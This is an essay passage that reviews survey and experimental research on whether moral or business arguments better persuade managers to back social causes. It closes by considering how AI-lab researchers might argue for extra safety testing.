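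In one survey, 141 working adults recalled raising a social issue with management. Two others covered 88 and 305 pairs of employees and managers, with employees describing their arguments and managers reporting how they had responded, including how much time and money they had given to the issue. Moral arguments worked best when employees tied them to the organisation's own values or mission. Rice Business' *Cause And Effect* gives the example of a clean drinking water campaign, which is easier to promote to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill. Managers seem to have responded because they expected to feel guilty if they refused, not because the argument inspired them.

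The experiment gave a less straightforward result. *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), a release from the American Psychological Association, describes how 170 adults imagined they were supervisors at a manufacturer and read business and moral arguments for adopting a green technology. They found the business argument more persuasive. Mayer suspects that, because the situation was hypothetical, they answered as they thought managers ought to.

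That may be right, but employees choose their arguments to suit their managers. Someone whose manager already cares about poverty is more likely to make a moral argument and more likely to succeed, even if the argument itself makes no difference. The surveys therefore show only which arguments accompanied success in real companies. The experiment avoided this problem by controlling which arguments people read, and the economic argument did better.

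At a developer with a public mission in its charter, employees can present a safety measure as part of the company's purpose. The surveys suggest that a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI asking for another month of testing might do better to cite the mission than to estimate the legal savings. At a company without such a mission, the same moral appeal could backfire by making safety seem irrelevant to the business. But the managers surveyed were deciding whether to support causes such as local charities and disaster relief, and helping a charity would not have let a rival overtake them.
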